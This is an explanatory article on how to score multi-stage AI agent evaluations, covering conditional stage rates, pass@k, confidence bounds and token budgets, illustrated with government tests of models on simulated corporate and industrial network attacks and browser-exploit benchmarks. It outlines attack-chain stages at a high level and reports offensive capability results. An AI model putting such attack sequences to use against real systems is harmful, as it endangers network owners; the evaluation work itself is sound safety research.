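# Scoring multi-stage agent tasks in which an early failure blocks the later stages

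## What makes a chained task hard to score?

A chained task, or chain, tests an AI system on stages that come in a fixed order, each of which needs the result of the one before. For example, to take over a simulated company network, a system might have to get onto one machine, find a password there, and use that password on a second machine. If the system never finds the password, evaluators can't tell how well it would have used it. This makes a chain harder to score than a set of separate questions, and the same attempts can score low or high depending on how the score is calculated. The choice of calculation matters because AI developers and governments use such tests to judge whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

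### Agents, runs and token budgets

An evaluation gives an AI system an input and applies a fixed rule to score the output. Chained tasks are given to agents, each of which is a language model plus the software around it (the harness), which passes the model's instructions to tools such as a command line and returns the results. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent always tests the model and harness together. Models behave differently from one attempt at a task (a run) to the next, so evaluators repeat the task and report a rate. Anthropic also warns that agents' mistakes can spread and compound because agents change their surroundings as they work.

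A model reads and writes text in small fragments, or tokens, and a token budget caps how many it may use in a run, which can decide the result. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, allows 2.5 million tokens per task in the short cybersecurity tasks it uses to track progress over time, and up to 100 million in its larger simulated networks. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the smaller cap understates what models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under that cap, and it solved the sixth on every attempt once the testers lifted the cap. A success rate therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget. In a chained task, an agent that runs out of tokens at stage two leaves the later stages untried, just as it would if it failed there.

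### Why tests for dangerous capabilities are often chains

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could pose a severe risk and would need new safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey of twelve AI companies' policies, found such thresholds in nine. The dangers the policies cover most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

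Developers usually set a capability threshold by working backwards from a disaster. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google identifies the main paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets its "critical capability levels" at the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to do so. A path to harm generally has several steps, so a realistic test of it will too. One of OpenAI's thresholds, reproduced in the *Common Elements* survey, already involves a chain of steps. It is met when a model connected to laboratory equipment completes the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat with no human intervention.

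Cybersecurity is the clearest example. Short hacking puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas real attacks "require chaining dozens of steps together", according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. It estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

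Judgements about thresholds now have practical consequences. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, might meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards at that level even during a model's development.

### One agent, three numbers

A stage is a part of a chain with its own test of success. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends defining a stage by a condition someone can check, such as "the integration tests pass", rather than by a number of turns or tool calls.

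The conditional stage rate is the chance that an agent passes a stage given that it has passed all the earlier ones. An evaluator can estimate it in two ways. One is to make many unaided runs, which start at the beginning of the chain with no stage supplied, and look only at those that reach the stage. The other is to start the agent from a prepared checkpoint, a state in which the earlier stages are already correctly done. *HEPTABench* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from particle physics. In the full task, the agent must work out, from a theory and a detector layout, which versions of a hypothetical particle an experiment could detect. One stage is a simulation of the particles that would produce the hypothetical one. The evaluator can leave that simulation to the agent or supply a finished and validated one, without changing the question or the marking scheme.

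Conditional rates combine by the chain rule of probability. If q₁ is the chance of passing stage one, q₂ the chance of passing stage two after stage one, and so on through n stages, then

end-to-end success rate = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where the end-to-end success rate is the share of unaided runs that complete every stage. Peng and colleagues give the smallest example: 90% on the first stage and 80% on the second make 72% for the pair. The rule does not require the stages to be independent of one another, because each rate already counts only the runs that passed everything earlier. It does require all the rates to come from the same kind of run. Rates measured from prepared checkpoints come from a different kind, and their product is an estimate of end-to-end success that may miss.

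An agent on a four-stage chain might have conditional success rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. It is good at three of the stages and bad at the second.

| Stage | Chance of passing once reached | Share of all runs that reach it | Share of all runs that pass it | Expected tries in 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 100% | 90% | 20 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 90% | 18% | 18 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 18% | 14.4% | 3.6 |
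| 4 | 0.9 | 14.4% | 13.0% | 2.9 |

The end-to-end success rate is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.1296, or 13%.

The average number of stages completed is the sum of the shares of runs that pass each stage: 0.9 + 0.18 + 0.144 + 0.1296 ≈ 1.35. That is 34% of the four stages.

The plain average of the conditional rates is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.8 + 0.9) ÷ 4 = 0.70, or 70%.

All three numbers are correct for the same agent on the same task, but they measure different things. The 13% is how often the agent finishes the whole task alone, and the 34% is how far it gets on average before it stops. The 70% is how well it does on a typical stage when all the earlier stages have been done for it. The agent would look weak in a report that gave only the 13% and fairly strong in one that gave only the 70%. Neither report would show that nearly all the trouble is in stage two, the blocking stage, where most runs stop.

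### An untried stage is missing data

The last column of the table shows that few runs reach the later stages, which is a second difficulty. Of 20 unaided runs, about 18 pass stage one and only about four pass stage two, so stage three gets about four tries. Suppose three of the four succeed. The measured rate is then 75%, close to the true 80%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends from about 19% to 99%. To collect 20 tries at stage three, an evaluator would need about 111 unaided runs (20 ÷ 0.18), or about 11 billion tokens at 100 million tokens per run. With only ten runs, there is a 14% chance that none passes stage two, and the record would then look the same whether the agent was excellent or hopeless at stages three and four.

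*HospitalBench* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on controlling a simulated hospital robot through chores made of five dependent sub-tasks. A run ended at its first failure, so fewer runs reached the later sub-tasks. Of 15 runs, all 15 passed the first sub-task, 8 passed the second, 4 the third, 2 the fourth and 2 the fifth. The conditional pass rates, which count only the runs that reached each sub-task, are therefore 100%, 53%, 50%, 50% and 100%. The final 100% comes from only two runs, by different models on the same chore (counting surgical instruments), so it is weak evidence that the last sub-task is easy.

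Counting an untried stage as a failure is fine when scoring the whole task, since a run that stops at stage two has failed to complete the chain, but it is wrong when judging a single skill. In the four-stage example, it would give the agent a 14% pass rate at stage three, even though the agent passes that stage four times in five when it reaches it.

Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond End-to-End Success*, found this error in a security test they had designed to measure memory. The agent had to find a value on a network, carry out a series of other actions, and then use the value again. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in only 5 of 15 runs, but in nine of the ten failed runs it never found the value, so those failures don't show poor memory. It succeeded in five of the six runs in which it did find the value. Six runs is a small sample, but a larger follow-up gave a similar result,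 with 63 of the 65 runs that found the value with no added message from the testers going on to finish the task.

When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on industrial control equipment, the model could not complete it. The institute declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office-computing part of the network. A later version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. The two versions differ, so this does not prove that the earlier one already had the industrial skill. But anyone who took the first result as reassurance about industrial systems was relying on stages that the model had barely attempted, if at all.

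The runs that reach a late stage may not be typical. They may have started from an easier version of the task, or completed the early stages more neatly than most runs would. A conditional rate measured on them is correct for similar runs, but it may be too high for an agent that someone has helped past the block.

### Strict chains and looser tasks

This arithmetic assumes a strict chain, in which a failed stage blocks everything after it. The HospitalBench chores are close to this. If the robot parks a trolley a few centimetres off its mark, it has to shift every later grasp to match, and if it fails to park the trolley at all, the run is over. In many other long tasks, an agent can fail one stage and still complete later ones.

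Some tasks have parallel parts. Peng and colleagues give the example of a hundred independent renamings in a codebase, which is a lot of work with almost no dependence between the parts. They contrast this with a change that has to pass from a database's structure to its storage, then to the programming interface, then to the programs that use it. The second task has fewer parts but a much longer chain of dependence. When the parts are parallel, the agent can try every one, so no results are missing and a plain average fairly summarizes how much of the work it gets right.

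The scoring rule can also be stricter than the task. Menzo and colleagues let test writers mark any stage as "gating", meaning that failing it removes the credit for all later stages. This suits a calculation that makes no sense without a valid earlier result. They argue that when two quantities can be worked out separately, an error in one should not automatically remove the agent's credit for the other. Identical work can therefore get different scores on two tests if their gates are placed differently.

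Other tasks allow alternative routes. An agent that cannot steal a password may find an unprotected service instead, so the conditional rate for "get onto the second machine" must cover both methods. A checkpoint built for one route may not work for the other.

A chained task is also hard to score when an agent can pass a later stage with an earlier one still broken, or go back and repair the earlier one. Retries within a stage don't cause this difficulty, because all that counts is whether the agent eventually passes. *FeatureArc* (2026) tests coding agents on a series of requests that build on the agents' own earlier code. Agents passed the first stage in 62.7% of runs and the whole series in 28.5%. Runs with a failed stage rarely recovered fully, but some still reached a working last stage, so checking only that stage would have overstated success. For tasks with branches or repairs, Peng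 and colleagues advise evaluators to simulate the possible paths instead of multiplying stage pass rates along a single path.

### Three approaches to a score

Evaluators can score a chained task in three broad ways. They can report the end-to-end success rate. They can give stage credit, either by counting the steps an agent completes unaided or by testing each stage from a prepared checkpoint. Or they can use a compounding-error model, a formula that predicts success on a long task from the chance of failure per step or per unit of time.

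The simplest such formula, pⁿ, assumes that each of n stages has the same chance p of success, with independent failures and no recovery. In the four-stage example, a constant rate of 60% per stage gives 0.6⁴ = 0.1296, exactly the end-to-end success rate of the agent with rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. The constant-rate agent would complete 1.31 stages on average, and the other agent 1.35. A test of ordinary size could not reliably distinguish the two agents by either measure, although one is mediocre at every stage and the other has a single weak stage.

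## What does the share of complete successes show?

The end-to-end success rate is the same for the constant-rate agent and the agent with one weak stage, which is fair if all that matters is whether the agent finishes the chain. Evaluators estimate this rate from repeated unaided runs.

The estimate assumes very little about the task. The evaluator doesn't need to know how many stages there are, which route the agent took, or whether passing one stage makes the next easier. Each run must be a fresh attempt, independent of the others and with the same chance of success. But the evaluator learns only whether each run succeeded completely, even if the run used a hundred million tokens.

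### How much ten runs can tell

If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a set of runs with no success, the usual 95% upper bound U is the rate at which so complete a failure would have had only a 5% chance. Setting (1 − U)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving gives

U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

U is 26% for 10 runs, 9.5% for 30 runs, and 3% for 100 runs. A quick approximation is 3/n, the "rule of three". In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) credits the bound to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who formalized it in 1983.

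Common ways of calculating an error bar don't work when every run fails. The textbook standard error is then zero, but this does not mean the true rate is zero, as Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Resampling the observed runs (the bootstrap) also gives an error bar of zero, because every resample of ten failures is ten failures. For this reason, *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum optimization, gives the exact bound next to its own count of zero.

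A few successes leave nearly as much doubt about the true rate. If three of ten runs succeed, the estimated rate is 30%, but the exact 95% confidence interval extends from about 7% to 65%. Narrowing it to ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 80 runs, or 8 billion tokens at 100 million per run. The four-stage agent, whose true rate is 13%, has a one-in-four chance of failing all of its first ten runs.

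How much an unbroken run of failures proves also depends on which success rates are being compared. Ten straight failures are five times as likely from an agent with a 13% success rate as from one with a 26% rate, so they are fair evidence for the lower figure. They are only 1.1 times as likely at 1% as at 2%, which is hardly any evidence. Kaur makes this comparison for harmful outputs. A tester needs 138 trials without a harmful output to double the odds that the rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, and 458 to increase them tenfold.

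Once checkers have ruled out a scoring error, one complete unaided run proves that the system can finish the chain. However many runs fail, the system may still be able to finish it, since its true success rate may be too low for the test to detect.

All these figures treat the runs as independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that testers who count several pages of one bank statement as separate trials can badly understate their uncertainty. Runs on a single simulated network have the same weakness, because they share its quirks. Milletarì and Kundu measured the effect of a related mistake, using 20 simulated tasks with 20 attempts at each. When they treated the 400 attempts as 400 separate tasks, the standard error of the average success rate was 2.5 percentage points instead of the correct 7.3. More runs on one chain improve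 the estimate for that chain, but they can't show how the agent would do on a different one.

### At least one success, or success every time

Evaluators use two measures for repeated attempts, with confusingly similar names. Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For independent attempts with success rate p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

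pass^k = pᵏ

In the four-stage example, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 75%. The chance that two attempts both succeed is 1.7%.

Pass@k is the relevant measure for an attacker who can retry freely, because one success is enough. A company that gives an agent the same job every day needs every run to succeed, which pass^k measures. This standard is much harder to meet, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 35% chance of completing ten jobs without a failure.

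Retries also make a record of failures less reassuring. After ten failures in ten runs, the 95% upper bound on the single-run success rate is 26%. An agent with that success rate would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another ten attempts.

An evaluator can estimate either measure from n runs by looking at every possible group of k runs. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) describes the pass@k version, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2021 for a code-writing model. If three runs in ten succeed, there are 45 pairs of runs. At least one run succeeds in 24 of them, and both succeed in 3, so the estimate of pass@2 is 24/45, or 53%, and that of pass^2 is 3/45, or 6.7%. Squaring the raw 30% success rate would put pass^2 at 9%, and Milletarì and Kundu show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too high on average.

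Counting the tasks a model solves at least once can rank models in the opposite order from counting the tasks it solves on every attempt. *Bank-World* (2026) gave models eight attempts at each of 25 banking tasks. In one setting, Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times, while Opus solved 17 at least once and six all eight times. Opus is therefore well ahead for someone who can't retry, although Gemini has a slight lead when retries are possible.

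Training can raise a model's average success rate while barely changing its chance of succeeding at least once in many attempts. Milletarì and Kundu compared a Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, on the 507 business tasks of *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). The average success rate rose by 4 to 15 points across the five business areas, but the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts hardly changed. The training had mostly made the model more reliable at tasks it could already do some of the time, so it would help an ordinary user much more than an attacker who can retry many times.

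For hard chains, pass^k is nearly useless for comparing models. An agent with a 13% success rate has a 0.004% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and no affordable test could distinguish that from a much worse agent's chance.

Both formulas fail when the attempts share a hidden condition. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves that, for a given average success rate, a shared condition that changes the odds always lowers pass@k and raises pass^k. Suppose that half of all networks have a flaw that the agent can exploit. It finishes 26% of its runs on those networks and none on the rest, so its average is still 13%. Ten attempts on one randomly chosen network now give a 48% chance of at least one success, compared with 75% for independent attempts, because retries don't help on half the networks. The chance of two successes in two attempts doubles, from 1.7% to 3.4%. An attacker who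 can try ten different networks still has a 75% chance of at least one success. An evaluator who tests on a single network will measure a rate near 26% or exactly zero, and the results won't show that the other kind of network exists.

### Why the rate stays near zero and then jumps

A model can get much better at every stage of a long chain with almost no change in how often it finishes. The table shows this for ten stages with the same conditional rate at each.

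| Chance of passing each stage | End-to-end success rate | Chance of any success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 2.8% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 10.7% | 68% |
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 99% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | over 99.9% |

In a ten-stage task, raising the success rate at every stage from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than three percentage points to the end-to-end rate, while the smaller increase from 0.80 to 0.95 raises it from 11% to 60%. The end-to-end rate is the product of the stage rates, so a one percent relative gain at each stage raises it by about ten percent, which is too small to notice when the rate is close to zero.

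Improving a single blocking stage can also produce a jump. If the four-stage agent's weak stage improved from 0.2 to 0.8 and nothing else changed, its end-to-end rate would go from 13% to 52%. An agent that can never pass one of the stages has an end-to-end rate of zero until someone fixes that weakness, however good it is at the other stages.

AI researchers have debated a similar pattern that appears as models grow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that in 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which smaller models lack and which appear suddenly beyond a certain size. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the scoring. Exact-match scoring, for instance, gives no credit to an answer that is almost right, so it hides steady improvement until some answers are fully correct. When Schaeffer and colleagues replotted the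 results with continuous measures, most of the curves became smooth, according to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025).

That explanation has only partly held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric accounts for some reported jumps but not all, because researchers have also found sharp changes in continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one such case, in which Gu and colleagues trained models on web text mixed with invented biographies. How much the models learned about the biographies changed abruptly with model size and with the proportions of the mix. The jumps remained when the researchers measured prediction error, which has no pass mark. Very large jumps seem to be rare when developers increase computing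 power in small steps, according to a review of the evidence in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

So a sudden rise in end-to-end success may reflect steady progress at every stage, a breakthrough at one of them, or an abrupt change in the model itself, and we can't tell which from the end-to-end rate alone. The rate is still a reasonable measure of danger, since an attack that works 60% of the time is far more dangerous than one that works 11% of the time, whatever the cause. It is weaker as an early warning, because an agent in the table that passes each stage 70% of the time has a three-in-four chance of finishing none of its ten runs.

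### The budget is part of the result

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the token budget changes success on seven benchmarks, with up to 12 models released between April 2025 and April 2026. The researchers ran each task five times in each condition, with caps of 5 million to 100 million tokens per run. When a run grew long, the model summarized its earlier work and continued. It could also rethink and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. The model learned whether each answer was correct in only one of the two conditions. For the two cybersecurity benchmarks, they reused earlier AISI results, all from runs with this feedback.

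On five of the benchmarks, they compared success at the usual evaluation budgets with success at their own larger budgets. Where the usual budget varies, the table gives the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
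| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two largest gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The usual budgets in software are already large, so the small gains there don't show that tokens are unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from a smaller budget and reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. HealthBench was the only benchmark on which a much larger budget made little difference. On AISI's suite of 71 short hacking tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

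A tight token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, and multi-stage tasks tend to be long. AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with less than 30 million tokens.

The token cap also affects estimates of how fast AI is advancing. AISI estimates the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. Across the past year's models, the upward trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

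If the success rate is still rising at the token cap, the measured rate is a lower bound on what the model could achieve with more tokens. The zero-success bound also applies only to the budget tested. For example, 100 runs at 10 million tokens with no successes bound the rate at that budget below 3%, but they don't bound the rate at 100 million tokens.

McFadyen and colleagues also split the improvement between model generations at large budgets into reach (how many tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs), efficiency (how few tokens it needs on those tasks) and reliability (how often it solves them). They did this for six benchmarks, leaving out The Last Ones because it is a single task. Newer models had greater reach on all six, and on three the gains were clearly concentrated on the harder tasks. Reliability improved on five, and efficiency on four. A low token cap can hide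 much of this progress, because the newly solvable tasks often need the most tokens.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers 15 agents on two benchmarks, shows less favourable results, with reliability improving only slightly while capability improved greatly. The two findings are compatible because they use different measures of reliability. Princeton's measure includes how well agents withstand disturbances and how predictably they fail, whereas McFadyen and colleagues count only how often a model solves a task it has already shown it can solve.

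A token budget can also go to one long run or be split among several short ones, which complicates pass@k. When McFadyen and colleagues divided a fixed number of tokens among ten runs, the chance of at least one success on Humanity's Last Exam was 61%, compared with 42% for a single long run. On FrontierMath, where each attempt needs many steps, the gain was under three points and appeared only when the total budget was close to 10 million tokens. With a smaller budget, one long run did better. Three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs even at the full budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) followed four agent systems up to 100 million tokens and found that they kept improving, but by the end more slowly than new, independent attempts would have. A pass@10 figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether each attempt had the full budget or a tenth of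 it.

The number of answers allowed within a run similarly affects the success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, the chance to resubmit added 25 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. A run with hundreds of submissions and reliable feedback contains many attempts, so its success rate is closer to pass@k than to the success rate of a single try. That suits a network attack, where trying a stolen password shows whether it works. But it overstates how well a model will do when its user acts on the first answer. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer in the runs without feedback, success fell on most benchmarks.

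## What does counting completed steps add, and what does it hide?

Before April 2026, no AI model had finished The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. Every model therefore had an end-to-end success rate of zero, but counting completed steps showed that some got much further than others. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps in an average run, while The Decoder describes the curves for older models such as GPT-4o as flattening out early in AISI's chart.

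Evaluators can give partial credit for unaided runs by averaging the number of steps completed across all runs, reporting the furthest point that any run reached, or giving some steps more points than others. All of these methods use runs already needed to measure end-to-end success. The extra work is writing a check for every step.

### Early stages dominate the average

Score each run 1 for every stage it passes and 0 for every stage it doesn't. The number of stages completed is the sum of these scores, and the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, even when the stages affect one another. The average score at stage k is the share of runs that pass it, Sₖ. In a strict chain, a run can pass stage k only after passing everything before it, so Sₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₖ, and

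average steps completed = S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ = q₁ + q₁q₂ + … + q₁q₂…qₙ

The first stage's pass rate, q₁, appears in every term of the average number of stages completed, while the last stage's, qₙ, appears in only one. No term can be larger than the one before it, so the first half of the stages always contributes at least half of the average. For the four-stage agent with pass rates of 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, stage one alone contributes 0.9 of the 1.35 stages completed on average, or about two-thirds.

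Suppose its developers make stage one perfect, raising that stage's success rate from 0.9 to 1. The end-to-end success rate rises from 13.0% to 14.4%, and the average number of completed stages rises by 0.15. If they make stage four perfect instead, the end-to-end rate rises by the same amount, but the average rises by only 0.014 stages. The two improvements are equally valuable to anyone who needs every stage completed, but the first raises the average about ten times as much.

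This emphasis on the early stages is useful when models are weak, because that is where they will mostly make progress. It is a drawback when the dangerous skill comes late in the chain, since a model can improve greatly at that skill and barely change its average score.

### Different agents, same average

Two agents can both average 16 steps on a 32-step chain but fail at very different points. One always stalls after step 16. The other completes the whole chain in half its runs and fails at the first step in the rest. The table adds a third agent, whose chance of passing is the same at each step.

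| Agent | Average steps | End-to-end success rate | Chance of at least one complete run in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stalls after step 16 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| Finishes half its runs, fails the rest at once | 16 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Passes each step 95.3% of the time | 16 | 21% | 91% |

For an attacker who can retry, the first agent would be useless for completing the attack on its own, while the second would be nearly certain to succeed eventually. The average doesn't distinguish them because it counts 16 extra steps in one run the same as one extra step in each of 16 runs.

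An average of 16 completed steps out of 32 is compatible with any end-to-end rate from zero to 50%. The rate can't exceed the average divided by 32, because every complete run contributes all 32 steps. It can be zero because an incomplete run can contribute up to 31 steps, so only an average above 31 guarantees that some runs finished.

The average is also much less precise for some agents than for others. The agent that always stalls would average exactly 16 steps over any ten runs. For the agent that finishes half the time, a ten-run average would have a standard error of about five steps, so it could easily be 11 or 21.

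Reporting the best run would distinguish the first two agents. But the best run tends to improve as the number of runs grows, even if the agent stays the same. The four-stage agent, for example, has a 50% chance of finishing at least once in five runs and an 88% chance in fifteen. Comparing best runs is therefore fair only between agents with the same number of runs. AISI's first chart of The Last Ones to include Mythos Preview had ten runs at the full token budget for some models and five for others.

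### Step counts on The Last Ones

The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four sections of a network, and the agent starts with access to the network. According to TechInformed, the first steps are reconnaissance and attacks on websites, followed by stealing passwords and moving to other machines. Later steps include reverse-engineering programs, capturing a system that controls other machines, and tampering with the company's software supply chain. The final goal is to extract data. The network has no active defenders and was built with a deliberate route for the attack, and the agent is not penalized for setting off alarms.

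McFadyen and colleagues explain that AISI's testers told the agents whether they had completed the whole task but gave no signal of partial progress. The agents therefore couldn't tell from the scoring which actions earned credit for a step.

The table combines results AISI published alone with results from a joint test with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The joint results are in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. All runs used up to 100 million tokens.

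| Model | Average steps of 32 | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | None reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | – | 6 of 10 |

For GPT-5.5 and the newer Mythos Preview, AISI's later post gives the number of complete runs but shows average steps only as curves. The average can't be worked out from the completions alone, since three complete runs in ten would fit any average from 9.6 to 31.3 steps. In the joint assessment, the most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, compared with 17 for Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI also note that the best completion records in earlier testing were six and seven runs in ten.

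When a report gives both the average number of steps and the number of complete runs, readers can work out how far the incomplete runs got on average. The first version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps over ten runs, or about 220 in total. Its three complete runs account for 96 of those, at 32 steps each, so the other seven averaged about 18. The overall average of 22 may not match any actual run.

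By the same calculation, Kimi K3's whole lead over Opus 4.6 comes from its single complete run. Its average is one step higher, but its nine incomplete runs averaged about 15 steps, slightly fewer than Opus 4.6's 16. The standard error of Kimi K3's average would be 1.7 steps even if those nine runs had all stopped at the same point, so a one-step difference is no evidence that it usually gets further. The complete run does show that Kimi K3 can finish the chain, which Opus 4.6 did not do in ten attempts.

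Completion counts from ten runs are imprecise too. The newer Mythos Preview had six completions and the earlier version had three, but two equally good models would differ by at least that much in more than a third of such comparisons (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). The newer version also completed a second network, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is further evidence that it is better.

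AISI's chart also plots completed steps against tokens used, which shows where a model slows down. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. On AISI's short hacking tasks, which test skills separately, the two models performed about equally well.

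GLM-5.2 may lack a skill needed at around step 11, or it may be worse at keeping a long plan going. AISI warns that these curves can't show which explanation is right. The difference matters for judging the danger, because a person or a second program might easily supply a missing skill, while a general inability to sustain long work would hold the model back for the rest of the chain.

### The untested industrial stages of Cooling Tower

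Cooling Tower, the simulated industrial attack, has seven steps, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing part, so we can infer little from its failure about its industrial skill.

A step count could not have filled the gap, because every later share Sₖ is zero for an agent that never leaves the office network, however good it is with industrial equipment. A score of three steps out of seven, for example, would only give information about the office network, though it might look like a measurement of the whole attack.

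The newer version completed three of its ten runs, so between three and ten runs must have reached the industrial steps. The share of those runs that passed the industrial part is therefore between 30% and 100%. Evaluators could narrow that range just by reporting how many runs got out of the office network.

### New ranges in late 2026

AISI calls simulated networks of this kind ranges, and by autumn 2026 it had built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on the hardest, which has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved it in none of its attempts. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra solved it 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped its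 twelfth run.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve independent runs, which puts the 95% lower bound on its success rate at 78% under the test's conditions. Some of those conditions favoured the model. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the testers had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

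Partial credit would add nothing to a perfect record like this one. It would be more useful for GPT-5.6 Sol, because zero successes could mean the model failed at the start or just short of the end. However, the steps are harder to define when the evaluators haven't built in a route for the attack. They can check for milestones that every successful attack must reach, such as control of a particular machine, but a fixed list of actions would penalize an agent for finding a different way in.

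GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run is hard to include fairly in an average. Counting it as a failure, or scoring it by the steps completed when it stopped, would lower the model's score because of a fault in the testing equipment. AISI instead reports that the model solved the range in every completed run.

AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security measures. The open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's model from June, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

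### A score of 32% with no full exploit

ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 41 tasks use real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. A model earns credit for progress through a series of steps. Early steps include getting the browser to run the flawed code or crash. In later steps, the model can read and change the program's memory, then redirect what the program does. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any instructions on the target. TechInformed reports that the benchmark measures 16 capabilities in all.

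Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the top of the ladder, on none of the 41 tasks, while the leading models averaged 20. UK AISI and CAISI label the overall scores "success rates" in their chart, so a reader could easily mistake Kimi K3's 32% for 13 working exploits.

The leading models' score is also easy to misread, since they earned 76% of the credit but achieved full code execution on only 49% of the tasks. Their partial-credit score is a little over twice Kimi K3's, but Kimi K3 never achieved full code execution.

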